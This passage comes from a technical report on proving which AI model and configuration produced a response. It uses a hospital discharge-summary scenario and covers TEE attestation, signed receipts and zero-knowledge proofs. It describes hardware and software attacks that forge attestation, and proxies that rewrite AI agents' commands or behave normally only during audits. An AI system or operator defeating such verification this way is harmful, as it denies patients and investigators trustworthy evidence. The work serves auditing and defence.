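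Companies that keep both secret can use an *attestable build*, a method that Imamura takes from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues. A public, inspectable build program runs in its own TEE, compiles the secret source code, and issues a signed statement containing three digests:

(source code, build settings, finished program)

This shows that the running program came from source code with a particular digest, but not whether that code is good. Imamura therefore adds a second program, which examines the same source code in a TEE and signs its findings together with the digests of the code and build settings. The verifier checks that both statements contain the same source and settings digests, and that the finished program's digest matches the one the live machine reports.

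In a small trial, Imamura ran a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave, one of the older TEEs that protect a single program. With this method, a company could run many examinations and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that verifiers specify in advance which tests they require.

Users also have to get the approved values from somewhere the operator can't quietly change. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) suggest a public log like the one Apple uses for its Private Cloud Compute service. An operator that gave one customer a special version of the software would then have to list that version's measurement publicly.

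### From the launch measurement to the weights

The launch measurement doesn't normally include the 64 gigabytes of weights, which the service loads later. In the system that Shiina and colleagues built, measured code extends the chain to the weights. The system runs Qwen3-32B, a model the same size as the hospital's, at 16 bits on one H100 in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine.

The weights, tokenizer and model configuration are downloaded separately. Their approved digests are fixed in a container image, and the hardware's attestation covers that image and its startup commands. A loader checks the downloaded files against these digests before the serving software, vLLM, can load them. vLLM also waits until another program has confirmed that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, so users don't have to check the GPU's attestation themselves.

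A verifier can follow this chain from the hardware's signature to the container image, then to the loader and its list of digests, and then to the weights. Replaced weights would fail the loader's check. Changing the list or removing the check would alter the container image, and the new digest would appear in the hardware's evidence. Kliukovkin proposed much the same startup check for ordinary servers, but an outsider had to trust the operator to leave it switched on.

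This supports the claim about the service's starting state for the listed parts. The hospital would also need to include its system prompt, chat template, adapters and sampling settings in the measured image or startup commands. Otherwise, someone could load a different prompt from a database, and the chain would still prove that the service started with the approved weights.

### Keeping the configuration fixed

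The processor prevents administrators from editing the virtual machine's memory from outside, but the claim that its state is unchanged also requires that the software inside give them no way to edit it.

A TEE that contained the settings page would still have allowed the prompt edit of 11 March. But an investigator who read the source code would have found the page and known that the launch measurement did not show which prompt was in use. If the hospital built the prompt into the image and removed the settings page, any remote login and any command for loading another model, every change would produce a new measurement. The ward's software would then refuse to connect until someone approved the new measurement.

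Because of isolation, the service also needs to hash its weights only once, at startup. Only the measured software can change weights that stay in protected memory, so if it has no command for doing so, the startup digest still matches the weights on 19 March.

Data that stays on an ordinary disk, such as a large collection of documents or training examples, needs different treatment because the host can change it at any time. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the hashes together, so the order of reading doesn't matter. For example, hashes of 3, 5 and 7 give a product of 105 in any order. The real calculation uses much larger numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. Each record's position goes into its hash, so the host can't substitute one record for another without changing the product. In their tests, this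 took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record.

### A signature for each response

For the response-link claim, the software inside the TEE can sign a statement about each answer. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, designed such statements for a service in which several parties submit private data to one model. Three of them matter here:

σ_M = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

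σ_in = Sign(H(input), nonce)

σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

H is a hash function, π is the system prompt, and Sign uses a key that never leaves the TEE. The first statement identifies the weights, including any adapter, and the second identifies the input. The third combines both with the system prompt and the output. If anyone later changes the input, system prompt, model or output, the digests no longer match.

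With a trusted execution environment, the receipt's signing key is better protected because only the measured program can use it. A verifier can read that program's source code to confirm that it signs only answers it has just generated and doesn't copy the configuration digest from an old file.

Duddu and He tested the design on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using Intel TDX and an H100. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds, and generating one answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. Hashing the weights for every answer would therefore have taken 20 to 30 times as long as generating the answers. The service instead hashes them at startup and reuses the digest in every later statement, relying on the isolation described above.

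Getting a new quote from the processor for each answer takes longer than making an ordinary signature. The service instead creates a signing key inside the TEE, gets one quote that covers the public half, and signs each answer with the private half. A verifier checks the quote to establish that the key belongs to approved software, then checks the signature on the answer.

The signed values omit the sampling settings, random seed and chat template, which matter to the hospital. If the measured code fixes these, the quote covers them indirectly. If a request can change them, σ_inf will be valid whether the temperature was 0.2 or 1.0. The hospital could cover them by signing the root of its complete twelve-field record instead of the weights digest, along with the seed and any settings that vary between requests.

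If a filter rewrites an answer, the rewritten answer needs a signature too. In Duddu and He's service, a second model checks each answer for private information, and if it finds any, the service has the answer rewritten. The final text then differs from the output in σ_inf, so the service signs a further statement linking the two. This lets a verifier trace the text from the first model to the user. If the hospital's content filter changes a draft on the vendor's computers, no signed statement links the changed draft to the model's output.

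### What remains for an investigator in May

Attested TLS is a form of *session attestation*, in which the user checks the machine once, when the connection opens. Shiina and colleagues' system works this way. With *per-response attestation*, as in Duddu and He's design, each answer comes with its own signed statement. Either can satisfy the user at the time, but they leave different evidence for someone who wasn't part of the exchange.

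After a TLS connection opens, both ends encrypt and authenticate messages with shared keys. The ward's software can be confident that the draft came from the approved service, because nobody else has those keys. However, the ward's software could have produced the same record itself, so a saved copy of the conversation doesn't prove to an outsider which side wrote the draft. The hospital runs both the service and the ward's software, so the investigator would have to trust the hospital's account of what passed between them.

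| The investigator's question | Saved session evidence | Signed response |
|---|---|---|
| Was an approved machine available? | Yes, for the machine that answered the nonce | Yes, if the hospital kept the quote for the signing key |
| Did it write this summary? | Only if the ward's logs are honest | Yes, if the digests match the notes and the draft |
| Which weights and prompt did it use? | Those that the measured software fixes | Those named in the statement |
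| Which temperature did it use? | Only if the measured software fixes it | Only if the software fixes or signs it |
| When did this happen? | Needs an outside timestamp | Needs an outside timestamp |

To use a signed response, the investigator needs the original notes and draft, the system prompt, the signed statements, the quote for the signing key and the approved measurements.

The date needs outside evidence because the hospital's own software chose the nonce. After the bleed, a dishonest hospital could restart the approved service and obtain genuine signatures on new text. It would struggle to make the service reproduce the old letter exactly from the original notes. If it added an instruction to copy the letter word for word, the signed input would no longer match the patient's notes. As with ordinary receipts, sending a copy to the family doctor or getting an outside timestamp would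 rule out most such attempts.

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a third arrangement, for chats, in which the system can sign one statement covering the latest question and answer, the model, the tokenizer and the whole preceding conversation. This suits an assistant whose answers depend on earlier messages, because a signature over the last question alone would omit much of what the model read. Using an automated prover, they found that the protocol met its security goals against an attacker who controls the host and the network. They treated the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit and assumed that the hardware works as promised.

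Session attestation can leave stronger records of particular events. Shiina and colleagues designed their system for AI agents that contact outside services. The system must log every outgoing message derived from a user's data before sending it. The log runs in a separate TEE and signs its records. In their main test, all 13,402 tool requests that the outside services received matched the log one to one. A hospital with such a log could show exactly what its model asked the laboratory system, but the log doesn't record private replies to the user, such as the draft itself.

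### Compressed copies and safety tests

TEEs can also link the hospital's 4-bit copy to the signed 16-bit weights without making the verifier repeat the compression. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the compression inside a TEE. The measured software hashes the original and compressed weights and signs both hashes together, so a verifier only has to trust that software and the hardware.

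Chantasantitam and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with TDX and an H100. Compressing the model took 813 seconds with measurement and signature, about 5% longer than the 774 seconds it took without them. This overhead is small for a publisher who compresses a model once and distributes it to thousands of users.

Schnabl and colleagues use the signed compression as the first of three steps. In the second step, an auditor and the model's owner each load encrypted files into a TEE, so the auditor doesn't see the weights and the owner doesn't see the test questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result with the digests of the model, test program and questions. In the third step, the TEE answers users' requests and signs each response together with the prompt, the model's digest and the audit result. A user can then confirm that the audit result applies to the model that produced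 the response.

The researchers suggest that an audit of the compressed model can stand in for one of the original, but a signed link between the two files is no evidence that they perform equally well. The researchers' 4-bit model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while a 16-bit version on a GPU scored 58.9%. The two runs also allowed different amounts of context, so compression may not explain the whole gap. The hospital should test whichever copy it uses.

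### What the protection costs

The published measurements compare different things, and few of them isolate the cost of the TEE itself:

| What the researchers added | Model and hardware | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, four processor cores, AWS Nitro | 2.04 tokens per second | 1.84 tokens per second |
| Measurement and signature for one response (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, TDX and H100 | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
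| The same for a 50-prompt session (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, TDX and H100 | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Signatures with a key kept in the TEE (Duddu and He) | Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, TDX and H100 | Baseline | 0.003% to 0.005% more time |
| Log of outgoing messages (Shiina and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B, SEV-SNP and H100 | 153.7 seconds per task | 154.3 seconds per task |

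Only the first row compares a protected machine with an unprotected one. In the others, the baseline already runs inside a TEE, so the figures measure the overhead added by the extra evidence. Duddu and He put the overhead of the protection itself at less than 7%, citing three earlier benchmarks, including a 2026 study of an H100 under Intel TDX. They didn't measure it themselves or give a separate figure for each model size, so the hospital should test its own model before relying on that number.

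The second and third rows show why it matters to hash the weights only once. Producing the evidence added 29 seconds to a single response. Hashing took about 27 of those seconds, mostly for the 15-gigabyte model, and the hardware's signatures took less than one. The 50-prompt session needed the same hashing only once, so its total time rose by only 13%. For a service that hashes its weights at startup and then runs for weeks, the added time would be negligible. At the speeds in these two studies, hashing the hospital's model would take two to four minutes.

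Running a model without a GPU reduces speed and raises the price far more than using a TEE does. Schnabl and colleagues' system produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version of the same model on an ordinary L40S GPU. At those speeds, a 500-token discharge summary would take four and a half minutes without the GPU and two and a half seconds with it. The price per token was about 48 times as high without the GPU. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches its figures for an ordinary processor without a TEE.) Confidential GPUs have made this comparison less relevant, but it still applies to an organisation whose TEE has no GPU.

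Memory also limits the size of the model. Qwen3-32B fits on one 94-gigabyte H100, with room left for the data it needs while it writes. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that confidential mode did not support using several GPUs together. Duddu and He write that operators can now connect several GPUs for larger models, but they used only one in their own tests.

Shiina and colleagues also provide some evidence that confidential hardware can support exact recomputation. They set the temperature to zero and turned on the vLLM option that stops other requests in a batch from affecting the result. They ran 723 tasks with and without the log, and the two runs of each task had the same model requests, tool calls and final answers. The tasks ran one at a time, so the experiment didn't test a busy service. An auditor could use the same settings to check a signed response by recomputing it.

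### Renting a machine or buying a service

An organisation that wants this evidence can rent the hardware instead of buying it. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services all offer TEEs for running models, according to Duddu and He. The hospital could rent a confidential virtual machine, install its own measured image and control every item in the configuration. It would have to build the loader, signing program and public record of approved measurements, or adapt them from open-source projects. Shiina and colleagues ran their system this way on Azure.

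The choice of TEE also determines whom the verifier has to trust. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor's maker signs the evidence, and a cloud company hosting the machine is outside the protected area. With AWS Nitro, which Schnabl and colleagues used, Amazon both hosts the machine and signs the evidence. They suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE so that each verifier can rely on the manufacturer it trusts, but a flaw in any one of them could then expose the secret data.

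The other option is to buy answers from a company that runs the model in a TEE. Shiina and colleagues describe Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing, which dates from 2024, and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to keep users' prompts secret from the provider. A service can do that without disclosing which weights it runs, since it only has to show that its software doesn't leak data. Before relying on such a service for its discharge summaries, the hospital should ask whether the measurements cover the weights, system prompt and sampling settings, and whether each response comes with a signature that an investigator could check months later.

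## Where trusted execution environments still fall short

Evidence from a trusted execution environment depends on secret keys inside the processor. Every Intel server that supports TDX has a key certified by Intel. Anyone who copies that key can sign a quote for any measurement, including the approved one, whatever software is running. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that a server's owner can copy the key with second-hand equipment.

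### Physical access to the server

Two teams disclosed three such attacks that September and October. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory modules.

| Attack | Memory type | Protection it broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
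| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM affects every system that uses these protections with DDR4 memory. The cost figure comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works. DDR4 is the older type of memory, so the hospital's new server would be exposed mainly to TEE.fail. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

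Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and that companies relying on TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as a laboratory problem. Their own equipment includes tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated signal analyser. They used it to copy the attestation key from an Intel machine with the best possible security status, "UpToDate". They then forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed Intel's signature check at the highest level. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs.

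Chuang and colleagues also used the forged quotes to pass off a genuine NVIDIA GPU attestation from another computer as their own, and ran a chat interface for language models with no protection while the checks passed. They copied a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. The hospital's receipts depend on a key of that kind, so a dishonest hospital could forge them without copying any of the chip maker's keys.

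If the hospital had copied these keys before the service opened, the backup machine could have written the summary of 19 March with its 4-bit copy and signed a receipt naming the approved 16-bit weights. Every check by the investigator would succeed. The family doctor's copy of the receipt would help only if the hospital had copied the keys after sending that copy.

### The chip makers' replies

Intel responded to the first two attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with this kind of access, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail and told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change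 how existing processors encrypt memory.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also places physical attacks outside what SEV-SNP protects against and announces no fix. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to researchers from KU Leuven and other universities. AMD sometimes goes further than its stated policy, and in December 2025 it began releasing a fix for a security processor fault that requires physical access to exploit (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). That fault was in firmware, which AMD can update, whereas memory encryption is built into the chip.

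The chip makers' position makes sense for the use they had in mind. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine wants protection from the cloud company's administrators and other customers, and it relies on the cloud company to keep strangers away from the hardware. But when a hospital wants to use its own server to prove its honesty, the hospital is the party under suspicion, and it has undisturbed physical access to the machine.

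Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, where participants use TEEs to avoid having to trust one another. BuilderNet, for example, uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions fairly. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

### Attacks that need only software

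An operator may not have to open the server to break its protections. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) broke AMD SEV-SNP with software that runs on the host. The attack let the researchers read and write a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, they say it succeeds every time.

AMD was able to fix this fault, and updates for its server processors were available in November and December 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), which appeared the following April, rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needs administrator privileges on the host. A hospital under suspicion has those privileges on its own server, so the investigator should treat the fault as more serious than its score.

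The investigator also has to check that the hospital installed the update. The attestation includes the firmware's version number, and AMD publishes the minimum version a verifier should accept, which is 5 for its EPYC 9005 processors and 28 for the 9004 series. A verifier that checks only the signature and the launch measurement could accept a machine that still has the fault.

Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *StackWarp* that SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees fail when simultaneous multithreading (which lets one processor core run two tasks at once) is on. In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD acknowledges a report that a malicious hypervisor can make the security processor read outdated data, which could undermine the same guarantees.

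Several studies concern secrecy rather than the model's identity. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a method for observing which parts of memory a TDX machine uses. Such a leak might reveal something about a patient, but the model would still be the approved one. A leak affects the evidence of which model ran only if it reveals a signing key.

If the hospital rents a virtual machine, the cloud company controls the host, so the hospital's staff can't run attacks like Fabricked. If it rents a whole physical server, the cloud company still controls access to the memory modules, but the hospital may control the host software. The investigator therefore needs to know which one the hospital rents.

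### Bugs in the approved software

Even with sound hardware, the launch measurement shows only which program started. If the serving software has a bug that lets a specially prepared request overwrite part of its memory, an attacker could change the system prompt or skip the content filter while the program runs. The measurement would stay the same, and the software would keep signing responses with a valid key.

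Existing run-time checks mostly record the order in which a program carries out its instructions. An attacker can avoid them by changing only data, as Spina and colleagues also acknowledged about their monitoring framework. Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, record everything that enters the program instead, since an attack of this type has to begin with unexpected input. Their method works as follows:

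1. The processor runs a small recording component inside the TEE, with more privileges than the application.
2. Whenever the host passes an input to the application, the recorder hashes it and adds the hash to a running measurement, which also reflects the order of the inputs.
3. The user receives the measurement with the answer, computes the expected value from the inputs they sent, and compares the two.

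An extra, missing, altered or reordered input produces a mismatch, and a hijacked application can't change the record because the recorder has higher privileges. The method doesn't prevent a legitimate input from triggering a bug, but Huang and colleagues treat that as a reliability problem, not a security one.

They built versions for AMD SEV-SNP and for Penglai, a research TEE. The added running time was small in most tests:

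| Task | Added time |
|---|---|
| Answering with AlexNet, an image classifier | 0.53% to 2.58% |
| Answering with LeNet-5, a much smaller one | 1.15% to 18.30% |
| Training a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters | 0.47% |
| Common database commands | 0.29% to 1.38% |

The ranges for the image classifiers depend on how many inputs the program processes at once. The hospital's model is about 250 times as large as that GPT-2 and runs on a GPU, so these figures are only a rough guide to its overhead.

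A larger obstacle is that the verifier has to know every input. This is possible when one person uses a private service, or when a model is trained on public data. But the hospital's service handles requests from many wards, so the investigator would need all of their notes, in order, to check the measurement for one letter. The hospital would have to supply the notes, but it couldn't leave out a suspicious request, because the measurement would no longer match. It could shorten the list by starting a fresh copy of the application for each ward or each day. Huang and colleagues also assume that the processor works correctly and exclude physical attacks, so their method does not protect against a forged quote.

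### Errors in checking the evidence

Many failures need no broken hardware or software bug, because the verifier accepts evidence that doesn't support the claim.

The simplest error is to check only a quote's signature. Automata provides code that many blockchain projects use to verify Intel quotes, and *Physical integrity* reports that Automata's test network accepted a *TEE.fail* forgery. Some of those projects also restrict which measurements or machines they accept, but any project that relied on the signature alone would have accepted the forgery too. Comparing measurements would have caught this forgery because its values were nonsensical, but a forger can just as easily enter the approved ones.

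Verification can also come too late. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier attested gateways let the client verify them only after it had sent its request. By then, the hospital's patient notes would already have reached an unverified machine. The ward could still reject the draft, so the late check harms privacy more than evidence of which model answered.

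Outsiders also can't always check the code that a measurement covers. Google publishes and signs the startup firmware for its confidential virtual machines but not the source code, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the firmware. Microsoft has published the source code of the layer that Azure places beneath the customer's operating system, but outsiders still can't confirm that the running copy came from that code.

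Some code can also run without being measured. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe its hardware, and these tables can contain code that the operating system runs. Researchers have shown that code in malicious tables can access protected memory, and the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced this on SEV-SNP. Intel's TDX can measure the tables if the operator sets it up correctly, but Google publishes no signed reference values for them, so the verifier has no official values to compare the measurements with.

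### Proxies in front of the service

Many companies send requests through a proxy that chooses a provider, keeps the passwords and handles billing. The proxy ends the encrypted connection from the user and opens another to the provider, so it can read and change everything that passes through it. Xie and colleagues describe what a dishonest proxy can do to AI agents that run commands on a user's computer. It can rewrite a command, replace a software package with a malicious one with a similar name, or copy passwords. It can also do this only when a certain word appears, and behave normally during an audit.

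A hospital gateway could do the same to a discharge summary. If the approved model writes "stop" and the service signs that draft, the gateway could still change the word to "continue" before the summary reaches the ward. The attestation would remain genuine. Ward software could detect the change by comparing the received text with the response digest in the signed receipt, but not by merely checking that a receipt exists.

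Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a proxy whose data-handling part runs in a TEE. The user's software checks that part before sending anything, and the rest of the proxy never has access to the text. The four types of attack they tested all succeeded against an ordinary proxy and failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds per request.

The protected part has 851 lines of code, few enough for someone to read in full. In a small trial, the researchers planted ten faults in it and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten.

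AEGIS proves that nobody altered the messages between the user and the model provider. It assumes that the provider is honest, so it gives no evidence of which model the provider ran.

### Hardware and services that offer no evidence

NVIDIA introduced hardware protection for its GPUs only with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026). NVIDIA also documents it for the newer Blackwell generation. An operator with older A100 GPUs can protect the virtual machine but not the GPU, where the model runs. Gu and colleagues add that NVIDIA's system has proprietary components and undocumented functions, which make its security claims hard for outsiders to verify.

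Ordinary consumer computers offer weaker protection. Darkbloom, a project by Eigen Labs, runs models on other people's Apple computers and uses Apple's security chip to hold keys. But the isolation comes from the operating system rather than from encrypted memory, and *Physical integrity* compares the strength of this isolation to that of a well-secured software container.

Commercial model providers often give customers no attestation to check. AEGIS treats these providers as ordinary web services because it can't assume that they will attest to anything or sign their responses. Even a service that runs in a TEE may attest only that it keeps prompts secret, not which weights it loaded.

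Surveys of what is available can give a more favourable impression. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, based on evidence from four vendors. It calls fifteen of them "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. This doesn't mean that customers can obtain the complete evidence, or that it withstands an attacker. The ratings also cover major providers' commercial services, so they have little bearing on a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server.

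The ratings also involve judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty methods and gave the same rating for five and a rating one step stricter for the other two. Ansari considers who might try to defeat each method, including a company that lies about which model it runs. The favourable ratings assume a cooperative operator, and none of the twenty methods is adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself.

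### The case for hosting by someone else

Companies that use TEEs reply that physical attacks matter only where an attacker can reach the machine. After the TEE.fail attack, Secret Labs, which runs confidential virtual machines, called such access essentially impossible in its cloud environments. *T-time attack analysis* (2025), an operator's response to another attack on TDX, likewise relies on trusted cloud companies not to tamper with the host.

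This argument has force because large data centres have guards, biometric locks and cameras, and someone would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and retrieve the results without a colleague noticing. More importantly for the investigator, the cloud company has little reason to help. It gains nothing if the hospital avoids blame for the bleed, and it could lose other customers if anyone discovered the fraud.

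The verifier still has to establish that the evidence came from the data centre. An attestation key copied from any one genuine machine can sign quotes for a computer elsewhere, so an ordinary TDX quote can't settle this. *Physical integrity* compares the main hosts:

| Host | Signed evidence of where the machine is | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | That Azure's own layer matches its published source code |
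| Google Cloud, standard confidential virtual machines | No | Firmware whose source code is secret |
| AWS Nitro | Yes, in the same signature as the measurement | Amazon itself, because Nitro does not encrypt memory |
| OVH, OpenMetal | No | Whoever presents the quote |

According to the article, anyone can start Google's published firmware on their own machine and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie quotes to its own machines. It already signs evidence for Confidential Space, a separate service that runs customers' containers.

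Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets any host sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The software for it was not yet available when the article appeared, and AMD had announced nothing similar. To reassure the investigator, the endorsement has to come from an independent host. The hospital is the suspect, so its own endorsement would only confirm that it has the machine.

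Another solution is Proof of Cloud, which Secret Labs and other companies started after TEE.fail. Independent witnesses check that particular machines are in a host's data centre. The project plans automatic methods, but so far people do all the checks, with a separate visit for each processor. Outsiders also can't yet search the public register that the project promised.

With either approach, the verifier can keep a list of accepted processors, as Chuang and colleagues also suggest. A key copied from a processor that isn't on the list would then be useless. If a host suspects that a key has been copied, it can reset the processor's identity, which invalidates old endorsements. But the machine that Chuang and colleagues tested still had the best security status after they took its key, so a host may not know when a reset is necessary.

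Using chips from several makers offers limited protection when one operator controls all the machines. The hospital could run every request on both an Intel and an AMD machine and compare the answers, but the same team attacked both makers' processors with the same cheap equipment. If both machines are in the hospital's basement, one dishonest operator can break both. Two independent hosts offer better protection because one honest host is enough to reveal a different answer. However, both hosts would need settings that produce identical results, and both would hold the patients' notes.

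### Which parts are mature

The basic functions of TEEs are mature, even though the technology is often described as immature. TEEs can measure software at startup, sign the result and run a 32-billion-parameter model on a protected GPU without much loss of speed, and large cloud companies sell the hardware for this. These functions are ready to protect against an outside intruder or a disloyal employee who can't reach the server, if the verifier requires current firmware. Signing each response also needs no new invention, although the published systems that do it are mostly research prototypes.

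Three capabilities are less mature: proof of where a machine is, firmware that outsiders can rebuild, and checks on software after startup. All three exist in some form, but the hospital couldn't yet buy them together as a finished product. Few commercial providers offer attestation of the exact model behind their service, and the reasons may be as much commercial as technical.

Current server processors don't resist attacks by the machine's owner, and better software won't change that. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that would lose their keys if someone tried to extract them, but one part of that research alone is planned to take four years.

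The location of the hospital's server therefore matters more than the brand of its processor. A TEE on the hospital's own premises would protect the service from intruders, but would give an investigator who suspects the hospital little more than the hospital's word. The same software in an independent data centre that signs for the machine would provide strong evidence, because the hospital would need an accomplice at the host or a new hardware flaw to fake it. An investigator who does not trust the host or the chip maker needs a proof that does not depend on either.

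## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

To make a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the operator first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. It can then prove the following statement about a response:

*The operator knows weights that match the published commitment, and a fixed rule applied to those weights and this input gives this output.*

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for large language models, writes the rule as

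y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the weights, x the prompt, r the seed for any random choices and y the output.

This is the response-link claim. With a proof for the summary of 19 March, the investigator would know that the approved configuration turns these notes into this letter. An administrator could edit the prompt an hour later, or replace the whole server, without affecting the proof, because the statement concerns one input, one output and a fixed set of numbers. The commitment still needs an outside date, like the root of 2 March, so that the hospital can't choose its weights after seeing the letter.

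In Song's version, the proof establishes that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits the committed configuration, but not which machine ran it. The backup machine could have written the letter, and a rented computer could have produced the proof a week later. The proof would succeed even if the 4-bit copy wrote the letter, as long as its text was exactly what the approved configuration would have written, and the investigator would lose nothing. But if the approved configuration would have written "stop" where the letter has "continue", the hospital could not prove the statement.

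### Committing to the weights

An ordinary digest of the weights is little use here, because a verifier needs the whole file to check any part of it. With a commitment, the operator can instead open chosen positions and prove that the values there belong to the committed data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common type of commitment, in which the operator encodes the data and then puts the encoded version in a Merkle tree.

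The encoding spreads any small change across many positions. In a *Reed–Solomon code*, the operator treats N numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and records its value at, for example, 2N points. The numbers 3 and 5 become 3 + 5X, which has the values 3, 8, 13 and 18 at X = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3, 9, 15 and 21, so three of the four values differ. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than N points, so altering a single weight among billions changes more than half of the encoding. Checking a few hundred random positions is then enough to detect the change.

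### Turning the network into whole-number arithmetic

A proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result, but ordinary floating-point inference can give different results on different machines. The operator therefore rewrites the network as an *integer model*. In Solberg's version, every weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127 with a shared scale. If the scale is 1/64, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × 64 = 19.2, rounded to 19. Sums of whole numbers are the same in any order. Solberg also defines every rounding, non-linear step and token choice in whole numbers.

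The proof then applies to the integer model, whose outputs can differ from those of the 16-bit original, so the hospital would have to test, approve and serve the integer version. Solberg's conversion program always gives the same result for the same weights, so anyone with an open model's published weights can repeat the conversion and recompute the commitment.

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a *finite field*, which usually means they keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime p. If p were 101, 60 + 60 would come out as 19, and a dishonest operator could pass off 19 as the true total. Solberg's prime is about 2.13 billion. The longest sums in the model's linear layers have 32,768 products of at most 127 × 127 each, so they total at most about 529 million, which is too small to wrap round. Every other step needs a similar bound.

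Next, the operator runs the integer model over the prompt and the response and records every intermediate value. These values and the weights form the *witness*. The response is already complete, so a single pass covers all its tokens. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) expresses this computation as C(x, w) = y, where C is a fixed network of additions and multiplications, x and y are the public input and output, and w is the secret witness.

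Solberg counts roughly 600 billion recorded values in the witness for a sequence of 16,384 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model, which is about the size of the hospital's. Each value has to follow from earlier ones, and the verifier can't check them one at a time.

### Testing a matrix product with random numbers

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose A holds a layer's inputs, B holds its weights, and the operator claims that their product is C. Each inner bracket is one row:

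A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The last entry of C, for instance, should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Instead of recomputing every entry, the verifier can choose a random pair of numbers, such as r = (1, 2), and do three smaller calculations:

1. Br = (5 × 1 + 6 × 2, 7 × 1 + 8 × 2) = (17, 23)
2. A(Br) = (1 × 17 + 2 × 23, 3 × 17 + 4 × 23) = (63, 143)
3. Cr = (19 × 1 + 22 × 2, 43 × 1 + 50 × 2) = (63, 143)

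If C equals A times B, then A(Br) must equal Cr, and here both are (63, 143). If the operator reports 51 instead of 50 in C, Cr becomes (63, 145), and the mismatch reveals the false entry.

The test saves a lot of work when the matrices are large. Multiplying two 5,120-by-5,120 matrices takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the test's three steps take about 79 million.

The test fails if the operator knows r in advance. For r = (1, 2), it could change the bottom row of C from (43, 50) to (45, 49), because 45 × 1 + 49 × 2 is also 143. The verifier must therefore choose r after the operator has committed to C. This false C passes only if the second number in r is twice the first, which happens 5% of the time when the verifier draws both at random from 0 to 9. In a field with p elements, each first number has only one matching second number, so the chance is 1 in p, and no other false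 C has a better chance. That is about 1 in 2.1 billion with Solberg's prime. Sable draws the random numbers for its checks from an extended field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so a false C has practically no chance of passing.

### Sumcheck: a test without the matrices

That test still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, including the weights. The *sumcheck protocol* avoids this by having the verifier ask about random combinations of the entries, and the operator's answers must be consistent with its commitments.

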